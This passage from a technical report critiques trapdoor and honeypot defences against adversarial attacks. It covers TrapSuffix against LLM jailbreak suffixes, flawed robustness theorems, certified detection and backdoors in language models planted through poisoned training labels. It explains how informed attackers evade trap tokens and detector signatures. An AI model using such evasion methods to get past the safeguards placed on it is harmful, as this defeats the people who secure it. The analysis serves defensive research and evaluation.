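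Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. With TrapSuffix, the reported average is 1%. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently a misreading of the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) But the 1% figure counts an attack as failed if its suffix contains a trap token, even when the model gives a harmful answer. The detailed results list 124 harmful answers in 1,500 attempts, or about 8%. That is still a large improvement, but the 1% figure is meaningful only if the system checks for trap tokens before it answers.

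The check found trap tokens in 109 of the 124 successful suffixes (87.9%). One attack produced 91 of those suffixes, all of which contained trap tokens. For the other four attacks combined, the check found trap tokens in only 18 of 33 successful suffixes (55%).

The rate of false alarms could also be a problem. Du and colleagues propose setting the threshold at about the 80th percentile of scores for ordinary text. In the experiments it was zero, so a single trap token was enough for a flag. A threshold chosen this way could flag up to 20% of harmless prompts. (What they call the false positive rate is something else, namely how often an attacker wrongly believes that an attack has worked.)

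In the same tests, two guard models, which are separate language models that screen requests or answers, let through at most 1% of attacks on average. TrapSuffix doesn't protect better than these guard models, which are the best alternatives, but it needed only about 16 megabytes of extra memory, while they needed about 16 to 29 gigabytes.

The designers also tested attackers who knew between 20% and 100% of the trap tokens and avoided the ones they knew. No attack succeeded at any level of knowledge. The test covered only 25 requests, one model and one attack, GCG. Without a defence, GCG had succeeded on 28% of requests, or about seven of 25, so zero successes is a real improvement. But with so few requests, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

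The choice of attack matters too. On the same model, the JSAA attack succeeded on 94% of requests without the defence. Against TrapSuffix, it succeeded on 5% with no trap token in the suffix, even though it wasn't trying to avoid the traps. The check can't detect an attacker who avoids every trap token, so the defence then depends entirely on the attacker's search getting stuck. A test of informed attackers using JSAA, preferably by outside researchers, would be more convincing.

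### Honeypots without a backdoor, and use in practice

Some language-model defences are called "honeypots" but don't need a backdoor. A language-model service could, for example, give suspected attackers plausible but useless answers. *HoneyTrap* (2026) presents a multi-agent defence meant to deceive attackers, which several cooperating models can do without a secret trigger in any of them. The success of such a decoy is therefore not evidence that a planted backdoor would work.

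DARCY, Trap-MID and TrapSuffix were tested on public datasets and models, not on services with real users. The secret-prompt method comes closest to practical use, since its designers also tested it in what they call real scenarios. A company using a secret trigger would have good reason not to announce it, so published papers are a poor guide to how often companies use them.

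## What the trapdoor proofs establish

Shan and colleagues supported the trapdoor defence with two theorems as well as experiments. Both theorems show that an attack will probably succeed if the network represents its image similarly to a triggered one. A detector relies on the converse, that if an attack succeeds, the network represents its image similarly to a triggered one.

### The two theorems

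Let x be an image, x′ the same image with the trigger for class t blended in, and A(x) the adversarial example that an attack makes from x. As before, f is the classifier and g(x) is the list of activations just before the final layer.

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor μ-effective if, for every image x that the network does not already assign to t,

Pr( f(x′) = t ) ≥ 1 − μ

Similarly, an attack is ν-effective on x if

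Pr( f(A(x)) = t ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ν

These definitions need a small correction, because a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image. For one fixed x, the probability that the trigger works is therefore either 0 or 1. The proofs treat the probability as the share of images on which the trigger works, which makes sense. In the designers' experiments the trigger worked on at least 97% of images, so μ was at most about 0.03.

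Theorem 1 assumes that the trapdoor is μ-effective and that the attack's activations are close to those of the triggered image,

cos( g(A(x)), g(x′) ) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1

The theorem states that the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. In the simplest case, the attacker blends the real trigger into the image, so A(x) is identical to x′, the cosine is 1, and the attack works exactly as often as the trigger does. The theorem is meant to extend this to attacks that produce nearly the same activations in some other way.

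Theorem 2 covers attacks that start from images drawn from a different distribution than the one the defender used to plant the trapdoor. The total variation distance ρ between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ), which is 0.92 if μ is 0.03 and ρ is 0.05.

In practice ρ is hard to estimate and could be large. If the defender used only colour photographs and the attacker uses only black-and-white ones, the event "this picture is in colour" has probability 1 for the defender and 0 for the attacker, so ρ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

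### The direction that detection needs

An attack can succeed by resembling the trapdoor, but Theorem 1 does not rule out attacks that succeed in other ways, and the filter misses those.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge this in a paragraph on limitations. They describe the trapdoor as a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack, and write that they have not proved that attackers will always follow it. They rely on their experiments with the six standard attacks as evidence that attackers will. But in their abstract they claim to prove analytically that attack inputs will have features very similar to the trapdoor's, whereas Theorem 1 assumes this similarity.

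Theorem 2 supports the conclusion that planting the trapdoor with more varied images will make the trigger work on more of the attacker's images. It does not support their further inference that an adversarial example then becomes more likely to fall into the trap.

Another gap between the theorem and the filter is that the theorem compares A(x) with x′, the triggered version of the same image, while the filter compares it with the averaged signature S. Suppose the cosine between A(x) and x′ is 0.98, an angle of about 11.5 degrees, and the cosine between x′ and S is 0.9, an angle of about 25.8 degrees. The angle between A(x) and S can then be as large as 37.3 degrees, which is a cosine of about 0.80. If the filter's threshold is 0.85, an attack that meets the theorem's condition can still get past it.

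### Where the proof breaks down

The proof of Theorem 1 replaces the statement that the trigger works with a statement about gradients. It argues that if the trigger reliably produces the label t, the direction from x towards x′ must be the main route to t, and it writes this as

Pr( ∂[ln g(x) − ln g(x′)] / ∂x ≥ η ) ≥ 1 − μ

where η is the slope supposedly needed to reach t. It isn't clear what this inequality means, because g(x) is a list of hundreds of numbers and η is a single number. Many of the activations are also exactly zero in networks of this kind, and zero has no logarithm.

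Even with a better definition, the step would not follow. The label at x′ depends on the scores there, while a gradient describes only how the scores change right next to a point. A network's scores can be almost flat around both x and x′ and change steeply somewhere in between. Zhang, Chang and Lee's watermark model, described earlier, is roughly like this. At the end, the proof also goes from gradients back to labels without an argument for that step.

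The next step of the proof is to write the attack's activations as g(A(x)) = g(x′) + γ and infer from the high cosine similarity that γ is small. But high cosine similarity doesn't imply that γ is small, because it doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine similarity of 1, yet their difference, (27, 36), is nine times as long as (3, 4).

The proof then treats γ as independent of x, which makes its derivative zero. The attacker computes a new change for each image, so γ will normally vary. A small quantity can also have a large derivative. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative reaches 10. Finally, the proof replaces 1/(g(x′) + γ) with 1/g(x′) without bounding the error. If one activation is 0.001 and γ adds another 0.001, the true value is half the approximate one.

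These problems affect Theorem 1 itself, which is false as stated, as well as its proof. The toy network from earlier provides a counterexample. It assigns the label t when two activations add up to more than 5. If the trigger always produces (10, 0), the trapdoor works on every image, so μ is 0. An attack that always produces (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the triggered image, so the theorem implies that it will always succeed. But its activations add up to only 1, so it always fails.

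The step Theorem 2 adds is sound, because it uses only the definition of total variation distance. But the proof applies it in an awkward order, which requires the attack to resemble the trapdoor on the defender's images, while the theorem assumes this only for the attacker's images. Reversing the order fixes this. The step then shows that the trigger works on at least 1 − (μ + ρ) of the attacker's images, and one could apply a correct version of Theorem 1 to those images.

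### A version that can be proved

The following repair is original to this report. The toy network is a counterexample to the theorem because it compares the activations with a fixed number, 5. Suppose instead that the final layer has no such offset, or bias, and computes the score for each class k as w_k · g, where w_k is a list of weights. Multiplying all the activations by a positive number then multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the winning class unchanged. Both lists of activations can therefore be rescaled to length 1 without affecting the label.

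Let v be the rescaled activations of the triggered image and u those of the attack. Then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) ≤ 2 − 2σ

The lead of class t over another class k on the attack's image is

(w_t − w_k) · u ≥ (w_t − w_k) · v − ‖w_t − w_k‖ √(2 − 2σ)

because moving a distance of √(2 − 2σ) can reduce the lead by at most that distance times the length of w_t − w_k. So the attack gets the label t if the triggered image gives t a lead over every other class greater than

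(largest ‖w_t − w_k‖) × √(2 − 2σ)

At σ = 0.98 the second factor is 0.2, so if the largest weight difference has length 10, the triggered image must give t a lead of more than 2. At σ = 0.9 the factor is about 0.45, so the lead must exceed about 4.5.

Researchers use similar reasoning to certify that small changes to an image cannot alter its label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of that work, explains that the gap between the two highest scores, rescaled by a limit on how fast the scores can change (the Lipschitz constant), gives a distance within which the label cannot change. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) sharpens the calculation by using a limit on how fast the gap between each pair of class scores can change. For the final layer, ‖w_t − w_k‖ is such a limit.

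The repaired theorem requires more of the trapdoor than the original did, because the share 1 − μ may include only triggered images on which t has a large enough lead. Shan and colleagues report how often the trigger produced the right label, but not how large the lead was, so their 97% can't be used directly as the value of 1 − μ.

The repair also measures distance between activations, not images, so it doesn't show which activations an attacker can reach by changing an image by at most 8/255. It also still shows only that inputs whose activations resemble the trapdoor's succeed as attacks, while a detector needs the converse, that successful attacks have activations resembling the trapdoor's.

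### Partial results in the other direction

Some theorems do describe where an attack on a backdoored model ends up. In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) sought to detect malicious backdoors when only a model's output labels are available. They studied an attack that searches for a single change to add to many images, with a penalty on the change's total size. For a linear model trained with squared error, they proved that the share of the change outside the trigger's area shrinks to zero as the number of triggered training images grows without limit.

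Their second result covers kernel regression, a simpler method that can approximate extremely wide neural networks. They proved only that the average change outside the trigger's area goes to zero. This is a weaker result, because large positive and negative changes can average to zero.

Both theorems apply to one attack objective, so they do not cover an attacker who adds a penalty for resembling the trapdoor. Guo and colleagues analysed triggers that are opaque patches, whereas Shan and colleagues' trapdoors are faint blends.

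An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how far a real network can be from the limit. They planted a 4 × 4 pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network, where it worked 99.87% of the time. If attacks always concentrated on the trigger, the largest value in each normalised change aimed at the backdoored label should have been unusually high. For about 47% of those changes, it was within the range they found for the other labels.

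Making the trigger stronger may not strengthen the trapdoor's attraction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns a single direction separating two classes. The learned direction lines up best with the trigger at a certain finite strength, and less well beyond it, because very strongly triggered images are so easy to classify that the training loss hardly pushes the model to learn the trigger any further. This result may not carry over to a trapdoor in a deep network, but it is a reason to test several trigger strengths.

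Neither Mu and colleagues' theorem nor Liu and Chen's covers every attack. The first, described earlier, applies to linear classifiers and guarantees only a modest alignment between the attack and the trigger. The second is about average probabilities.

### Two adversarial examples with nothing in common

Carlini gave a short argument that seems to show a limit on any detector of this kind. Suppose an attacker can make two adversarial examples from the same image whose activations are orthogonal (their cosine similarity is 0), and picks one of the two at random. Carlini concludes that the detector can't catch more than 50% of these attacks, since it supposedly can't recognise both examples.

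This is true only if the threshold is high enough. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.707 with the signature (1, 1). A filter that flags every cosine above 0.6 catches both examples and detects 100% of the attacks.

For two orthogonal lists of activations g₁ and g₂ and any signature S,

cos(g₁, S)² + cos(g₂, S)² ≤ 1

Both cosines can exceed the threshold τ only if 2τ² is less than 1, which means τ is below about 0.707. At a higher threshold the filter can flag at most one of the two, and Carlini's limit of 50% holds. Whether a trapdoor filter's threshold is that high depends on the model and on the false positive rate the defender accepts.

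The argument extends to lower thresholds if the attacker has a larger number of orthogonal examples. The squared cosines still add up to at most 1, so a filter with threshold τ can flag fewer than 1/τ² examples. With a threshold of 0.5, it can flag at most three. If the attacker picks one of ten at random, the filter detects it at most 30% of the time.

Such examples may be hard to find, though. In the networks for digits and traffic signs, the activations the filter reads are never negative, so two lists of activations are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. Both examples must also get the wrong label and stay within the budget. Carlini offers no such pair, and his successful attack did not need one.

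The limit also assumes a single signature for each class, so the argument does not rule out all trapdoor detectors. A defender who plants two trapdoors for the class might have a separate signature matching each of the two examples, and could then catch both at any threshold.

### The guarantee a defender would want

A useful guarantee has to cover every change within the budget, however the attacker finds it. Let D(x) be 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it lets x through. The defender first limits false alarms on harmless images to a share α, such as 5%:

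Pr( D(x) = 1 ) ≤ α

The guarantee is then

Pr( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and D(x + δ) = 0 ) ≤ β

where x is a random harmless image that the network classifies correctly. In words, at most a share β of images have any permitted change that is both misclassified and unflagged. For a trapdoor filter, this means that for all but a share β of images, every permitted change that produces a wrong label t must have a cosine with the signature for t above that class's threshold.

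An experiment replaces "some δ" with the δ that an attack found. It can show that β is large but not that it is small, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack succeeded every time at a 5% false positive rate, which shows that β was close to 1 for the network they tested.

The limit on false alarms is essential because a detector that flags every image achieves β = 0. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) includes false alarms in a single measure, robust risk with detection. An image counts as a failure if the system rejects or mislabels the original, or if it accepts and mislabels any permitted altered version. This risk is at most the ordinary error rate plus α plus β. Shan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 13.1% of ordinary images, so with 5% false alarms its risk could be as high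 as 18.1% even if β were zero.

Guarantees of this kind exist for detectors without a trapdoor. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) described an early one. The method computes an outer bound on the final-layer activations that a permitted change to an image could produce. If the label is the same everywhere inside that bound, the image cannot be adversarial. The method flags all other images, including every adversarial example in the test set and some harmless ones.

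Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, measured the downside of a similar guarantee. If a network's scores can change only slowly, a small change to a correctly classified image can't give a wrong class a large lead. The lead is at most √2 · L · ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the largest change allowed, measured in Euclidean distance. A detector that flags every input with a smaller lead than this will catch every successful attack within that limit, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. It will also flag harmless images on which the network is unsure.

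They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network built so that L is 1. The budgets below use pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Budget (Euclidean distance) | Attacks caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

The trapdoor experiments allowed much larger changes. Altering all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, and a detector with this type of guarantee for all changes up to that size would flag nearly every harmless image. Even with changes limited to a distance of 0.1, less than half a brightness level per value if spread evenly, the false positive rate is twice the 5% that Shan and colleagues used.

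No useful value of L is available for ordinary networks, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, these detectors caught all the attacks in the main tests, but the proof covered only about 62% to 83% of them. Checking whether the proof covers a particular attack requires the original image, which a defender doesn't have. The percentages therefore describe only the attacks in these tests and don't give a value for β.

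No published proof seems to give a useful β for a trapdoor detector at any budget. To show an improvement over the detectors without a trapdoor, such a proof would have to establish a similar β with fewer false alarms.

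## What theory allows a defender with a secret

In cryptography, a short secret key can protect a message even if everything else about the system is public. A defender who plants a trapdoor hopes the trigger will work like such a key. Theory gives this hope limited support. A secret can make adversarial examples hard to find, though not stop them from existing, and the proofs of this difficulty cover only specially constructed data, not photographs.

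### Two kinds of guarantee

An existence guarantee states that, for nearly every image, no harmful input exists within the budget. The guarantee with the share β in the previous section is an example. Such a guarantee covers every permitted change, including the one someone with the key would choose, so keeping the key secret can't make it stronger.

A computational guarantee allows harmful inputs to exist but states that no efficient attacker is likely to find one. An algorithm is efficient, in the usual sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Write k for the defender's key, D_k for the detector that uses it, and A for an attacker who knows the classifier f but not k. If A chooses the change δ, the guarantee is

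Pr( ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and D_k(x + δ) = 0 ) ≤ β, for every efficient A

The probability is over the image, the key and the attacker's random choices. Encryption with a 128-bit key works the same way. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would find the right one, but nobody has enough computing power to do it.

For a detector of ordinary photographs, a secret key adds little to what a detector without a key could do, even if the key is hidden so well that unlimited computing power would not help the attacker. An averaging argument shows this. Suppose the keyed detector flags a share α of harmless images, and an attacker with unlimited computing power but no key succeeds on a share β. The defender could instead use a detector without a key that flags an input if the keyed detector would flag it under more than half of the possible keys, with each key weighted by its probability given what the attacker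 can see.

At most a share 2α of harmless images can be flagged by more than half of the keys, because otherwise the average false-alarm rate over all keys would exceed α. Likewise, at most a share 2β of images can have a harmful change that at least half of the keys let through, because otherwise the attacker could choose those changes and succeed on more than a share β of images. A detector can therefore work without a secret by flagging an image whenever more than half of the keys would flag it. With α at 5% and β at 1%, this detector flags at most 10% of harmless images and stops every permitted attack on at least 98% of images.

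The random samples of neurons that Shan and colleagues added to their filter are this kind of key. An attacker who looks for an image that passes most samples is looking for a change that most keys let through. The randomness can still help if that search requires more computation than the attacker can manage, which would be a computational guarantee.

The averaging argument assumes that harmless inputs do not depend on the key, which is true of ordinary photographs. It fails if honest senders use the key to mark their inputs.

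### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, so a guarantee that such a detector exists also guarantees that such a classifier exists. Under the measure of robust risk from the previous section, rejecting an unaltered image also counts as a failure.

The classifier receives an image z, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts z, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one the detector accepts and uses that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

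To see why this works, take an original image x on which the detector does not fail, and suppose the attacker has moved it by at most ε/2 to z. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image z′ first, but

‖z′ − x‖ ≤ ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

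so the detector's guarantee covers z′ as well, and its label is also correct. The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's at ε.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each digit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, the receiver can notice up to two wrong digits in a block but can correct only one.

This classifier is impractical because it must search for the nearest accepted image, and there is no easy way to do that with a neural network. But building it requires no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. If so, readers should be as sceptical of a detector that implies a far better classifier as they would be of a claim to have built that classifier.

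Limits proved for classifiers also carry over to detectors, but at twice the distance. (Tramèr's text gives half the distance, which the theorem does not support.)

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Certified results, which rest on proofs, fit the theorem much better. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

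The same check applies to the trapdoor defence. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels and false alarms contribute up to 18.1% to its risk, and the filter missed at most 6% of the adversarial examples from any of the six attacks. The total is at most 24.1%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 75.9%. If we take the budget to be 8/255 for all six attacks, the claim implies a classifier with 75.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier in 2021 had about 79%.

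The trapdoor results would therefore have passed, partly because the network's ordinary accuracy was low. Yet the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded every time at 8/255. The check can expose an implausibly good claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. There was also reason to doubt the trapdoor results because, if they were right, planting a few faint squares would have worked nearly as well as the best adversarial training.

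### A certified radius without a secret

A defender does not need to plant a backdoor to guarantee that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and gives the image the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much an attacker can alter the image without changing that label.

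The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each brightness value. Suppose the network gives the most common label to at least a share p_A of noisy copies and every other label to at most a share p_B. Then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

in Euclidean distance can alter the smoothed label. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

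Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of "cat" labels falls to

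Φ(1.28 − d/σ)

which is about 68% at d = 0.4 and reaches 50%, a tie, at d = 0.64. Any other classifier that starts with 90% "cat" keeps at least as many of those labels after the same move.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers any change that moves each of the 3,072 values by up to about 2.9 brightness levels. To cover 8 levels with the same noise, the network would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies "cat".

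The theorem holds for any network and doesn't depend on a secret, so the attacker may know the weights, the noise level and the whole method. The defender can't compute the shares exactly for a neural network and must estimate them from a sample, with a small chance of error.

Smoothing takes extra computing time and lowers accuracy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences such as smoothing as often impractical because of the computation they require. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy when there was no attack. At a radius of 3.0, which required heavier noise, they certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack was 44%.

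Smoothing can also be used for detection, because Tramèr proved the converse result that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. Suppose the smoothed classifier labels a photograph correctly with a radius of 0.64, and the defender accepts only inputs with at least that radius. An attacker who moves the photograph by less than 1.28 can't get a wrong label accepted. If one were accepted, the point halfway between the original and altered photographs would be less than 0.64 from both, so it would need to have both labels, which is impossible.

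This detector rejects every harmless image with a radius below 0.64, which may be a large share of them. A trapdoor with an existence guarantee would be useful if it achieved the same coverage while rejecting fewer images or losing less accuracy.

### Signatures that an attacker can't forge

Tramèr's reduction does not apply to a detector with only a computational guarantee. Such a detector may accept some mislabelled images near x that attackers can't find. The reduction builds a classifier that searches for an accepted image with unlimited computing power, so it may find one of these mislabelled images and return the wrong label. A computational guarantee may therefore avoid the barrier.

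Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that this is possible for some tasks. They used digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key sign a message and anyone with the matching public key check the signature. An efficient attacker who has the public key and some signed messages can't produce a valid signature for a new message, except with negligible probability.

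One construction starts with any classifier that usually works but is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each input carries a signature, which a new classifier checks first. If the signature is invalid, the new classifier rejects the input, and otherwise it returns the old classifier's label.

If an attacker changes only the signature, the picture and therefore its label stay the same. Changing the picture requires a new signature, which an efficient attacker can't forge. Harmful inputs still exist, though, because someone with unlimited time could alter the picture and try every possible signature until one passed. The signature is short, so the result would still be close to the original.

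The classifier needs the public key, but a standard learning task provides only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a fresh pair of keys for every example and include the public key in the input. The attacker could then replace that key with their own and sign the altered picture. Garg and colleagues prevent this with an error-correcting code, which spreads the public key over so many bits that the attacker can't change enough of them to replace it.

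Distance here is the number of changed bits. Suppose the original classifier mislabels 5% of pictures, and an attacker can fool it on 90% by changing 10 bits. Suppose also that a signature has 300 bits and that the code can correct 1,000 changed bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power then needs to change at most 310 bits to succeed on 90% of pictures. An efficient attacker who may change 1,000 bits succeeds on only about 5%, essentially the pictures that the classifier got wrong anyway. (The sizes are invented. The theorem describes what happens as the inputs grow, and it assumes that sufficiently hard cryptographic problems exist.)

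Classifiers that must always give a label can't reject suspicious inputs, so Garg and colleagues built a second task for them. Each input holds many copies of a signature string and is labelled 1 if it contains a valid signature and 0 if it does not. The attacker has to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, and turning a 1 into a 0 means damaging every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds, but one with unlimited computing power can forge a signature for every input labelled 0, which is half of them.

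Neither task resembles ordinary image recognition, because photographs don't come with signatures. A camera could sign its pictures, and software could then reject altered files, but this would work equally well with any classifier. Compressing or resizing a picture would invalidate the signature, and a photograph of a traffic sign with a misleading sticker on it would still get a valid one. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with natural tasks such as image classification.

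The secret also serves a different purpose from a trapdoor's trigger. A signature marks honest inputs, and an attacker who alters them loses the mark. In a trapdoor defence, honest inputs are unmarked, and the defender hopes that attackers will produce a mark by accident. They don't have to, and Carlini's attack avoided it. The classifier in the signature scheme contains no secret, so publishing its weights does no harm.

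Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose adversarial examples for a classifier exist noticeably more often than any efficient attacker can find them, and data for the task is easy to sample. Then one can efficiently generate puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Each puzzle is built from problems of the form "find a permitted change that makes this classifier mislabel this image".

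If such puzzles exist, then P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. A computational guarantee of this kind for a trapdoored network would therefore have to rest on an unproved assumption, as most of cryptography does. This argument applies when the attacker can read the whole defence or work it out from the weights, because the puzzle contains a full description of the classifier.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

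Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask what must be possible for any learning task when both sides have limited computing power. They study a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Both can draw labelled examples of the task, and each can use only circuits (fixed arrangements of logic gates) up to a certain size. The labels are 0 and 1, and r is the error rate that counts as low.

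The game can be played in three ways:

| Scheme | What the players do | What makes it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Alice trains an accurate classifier, gives it to Bob and sends him test inputs to label. | Bob can't tell the test inputs from ordinary data and gets more than 2r of them wrong, but someone who trained a model from scratch could label them well. |
| Defence | Bob trains an accurate classifier and gives it to Alice, who sends back inputs. | Bob accepts ordinary inputs but raises an alarm if his classifier gets more than 7r of Alice's inputs wrong. |
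| Transferable attack | Alice sends inputs without seeing any model of Bob's. | Bob can't tell them from ordinary data and gets more than 2r of them wrong, whatever model he trains. |

By the theorem, at least one of these schemes exists for every task that sufficiently small circuits can learn. The watermark and the defence are secure only against opponents whose circuits are somewhat smaller than √S, where S is the larger circuit size in the theorem. Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender needs about the square of the attacker's computing budget.

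The proof uses a game between circuits that create watermarks and circuits that try to defeat them. A standard result in game theory guarantees each side a best random mixture of strategies. If the side that defeats watermarks does well enough, Bob can use its mixture as a defence. He runs it on Alice's inputs and raises an alarm if it detects a test or if its labels differ too often from his classifier's. If the defeating side does badly, Alice's mixture gives either a watermark or a transferable attack, depending on whether somebody who trains a model from scratch can label her inputs well. The square appears because a mixture may need about as many circuits as each circuit has gates.

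The guarantees are weak. In the formal version, the defence need only accept a batch of ordinary inputs with probability 13/24 (about 54%), and an attack that causes too many errors may go unnoticed with probability up to 11/24 (about 46%). The theorem also guarantees only that one of the schemes exists at each input size, and which one could vary with the size. It does not identify which exists for recognising photographs.

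The watermark is the closest match for a model owner with a secret trigger. The owner knows inputs on which anyone using the model will unknowingly give wrong answers, and can use them to show that somebody has copied it. But this only tests other people's models and does not protect the owner's own. The watermark succeeds only if the inputs fool whoever holds the model, so to that person it is a successful attack.

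In the theorem, Bob trains an accurate classifier and gives it to the attacker in full. He can detect attacks because he has more computing power than the attacker, not because he planted a trigger. The theorem therefore gives the owner no reason to plant a trapdoor.

It also describes a different kind of attack, one with no perturbation budget. Alice may send any inputs, but Bob may use any difference from ordinary data to expose them. He also judges a whole batch at once, while a trapdoor filter checks each image separately.

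Głuch and colleagues describe tasks that have both a watermark and a defence, where the rule to be learned comes from a class of limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For such tasks, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. But modern neural networks can represent so many rules that standard guarantees based on VC dimension give little useful information about them.

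The example of a transferable attack relies on cryptography. A hidden line through the centre of a circle splits the circle's points into two classes, and half of the examples are encrypted. Alice learns roughly where the line is and encrypts a point close to it. Bob is likely to mislabel points near the line, but the encryption stops him from noticing that Alice has chosen one. The encryption also allows one input to have several correct answers, so the task doesn't quite fit the setting of the main theorem. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack must involve some computational hardness of this sort.

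### Learning the trigger from examples

The most closely related recent theorem concerns whether someone can plant a trigger that nobody else could reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The trigger can be a complicated rule that depends on a secret key, such as whether the words at certain secret positions satisfy a condition.

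To install the backdoor, the training procedure has to learn the rule from labelled examples. Anyone else who runs the same procedure on as many examples of the same kind will get a model that recognises the trigger with the same expected accuracy. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the original training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position, the backdoor's success and the accuracy of the reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

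Kaneko wrote about malicious backdoors, which an attacker plants. With trapdoors, the defender plants the trigger, so applying Kaneko's result to them is an inference. It seems reasonable, since Shan and colleagues also taught the network its triggers through labelled images. If it holds, a more elaborate trigger with a secret key would give no cryptographic protection against someone who has enough labelled examples of it.

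However, someone attacking a trapdoor does not start with such examples. Kaneko assumes that the person reconstructing the rule has them, and notes that access to the weights does not automatically provide them. Carlini's method of estimating the signature suggests that ordinary attacks can produce a rough substitute, but the theorem does not cover examples obtained that way.

The result also doesn't cover owners who use the key in other ways, such as setting the weights directly or controlling the random numbers used in training. The known constructions of undetectable backdoors use these methods, but they are designed to hide a backdoor rather than to make adversarial examples hard to find.

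We found no theorem from 2026 or earlier that gives an existence or computational guarantee for a trained trapdoor in an ordinary neural network. A computational guarantee would need a precise assumption about why an attacker who has the weights can't find an input that is misclassified and avoids the signature. Such an assumption would be hard to defend for the basic design, because gradient descent found these inputs on CIFAR-10 within the original budget.

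## Whether a defensive backdoor can be hidden and kept in place

In the tests by Shan and colleagues described earlier, an attacker gained little from scanning a network for trapdoors or from retraining a copy to ignore them. But the tests are weaker evidence of secrecy than this result suggests, because the scanner can recover triggers even when it doesn't flag the network.

### What the scanner misses

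Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, described the scanner, and four of them also designed the trapdoor defence. For each label t, the scanner looks for the smallest trigger that makes the network assign t to almost any image. It minimises

ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

where x′ is an image with the candidate trigger blended in, m is the trigger's mask, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The weight λ changes during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of images.

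A backdoored label needs an unusually small trigger. To find such labels, the scanner computes

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

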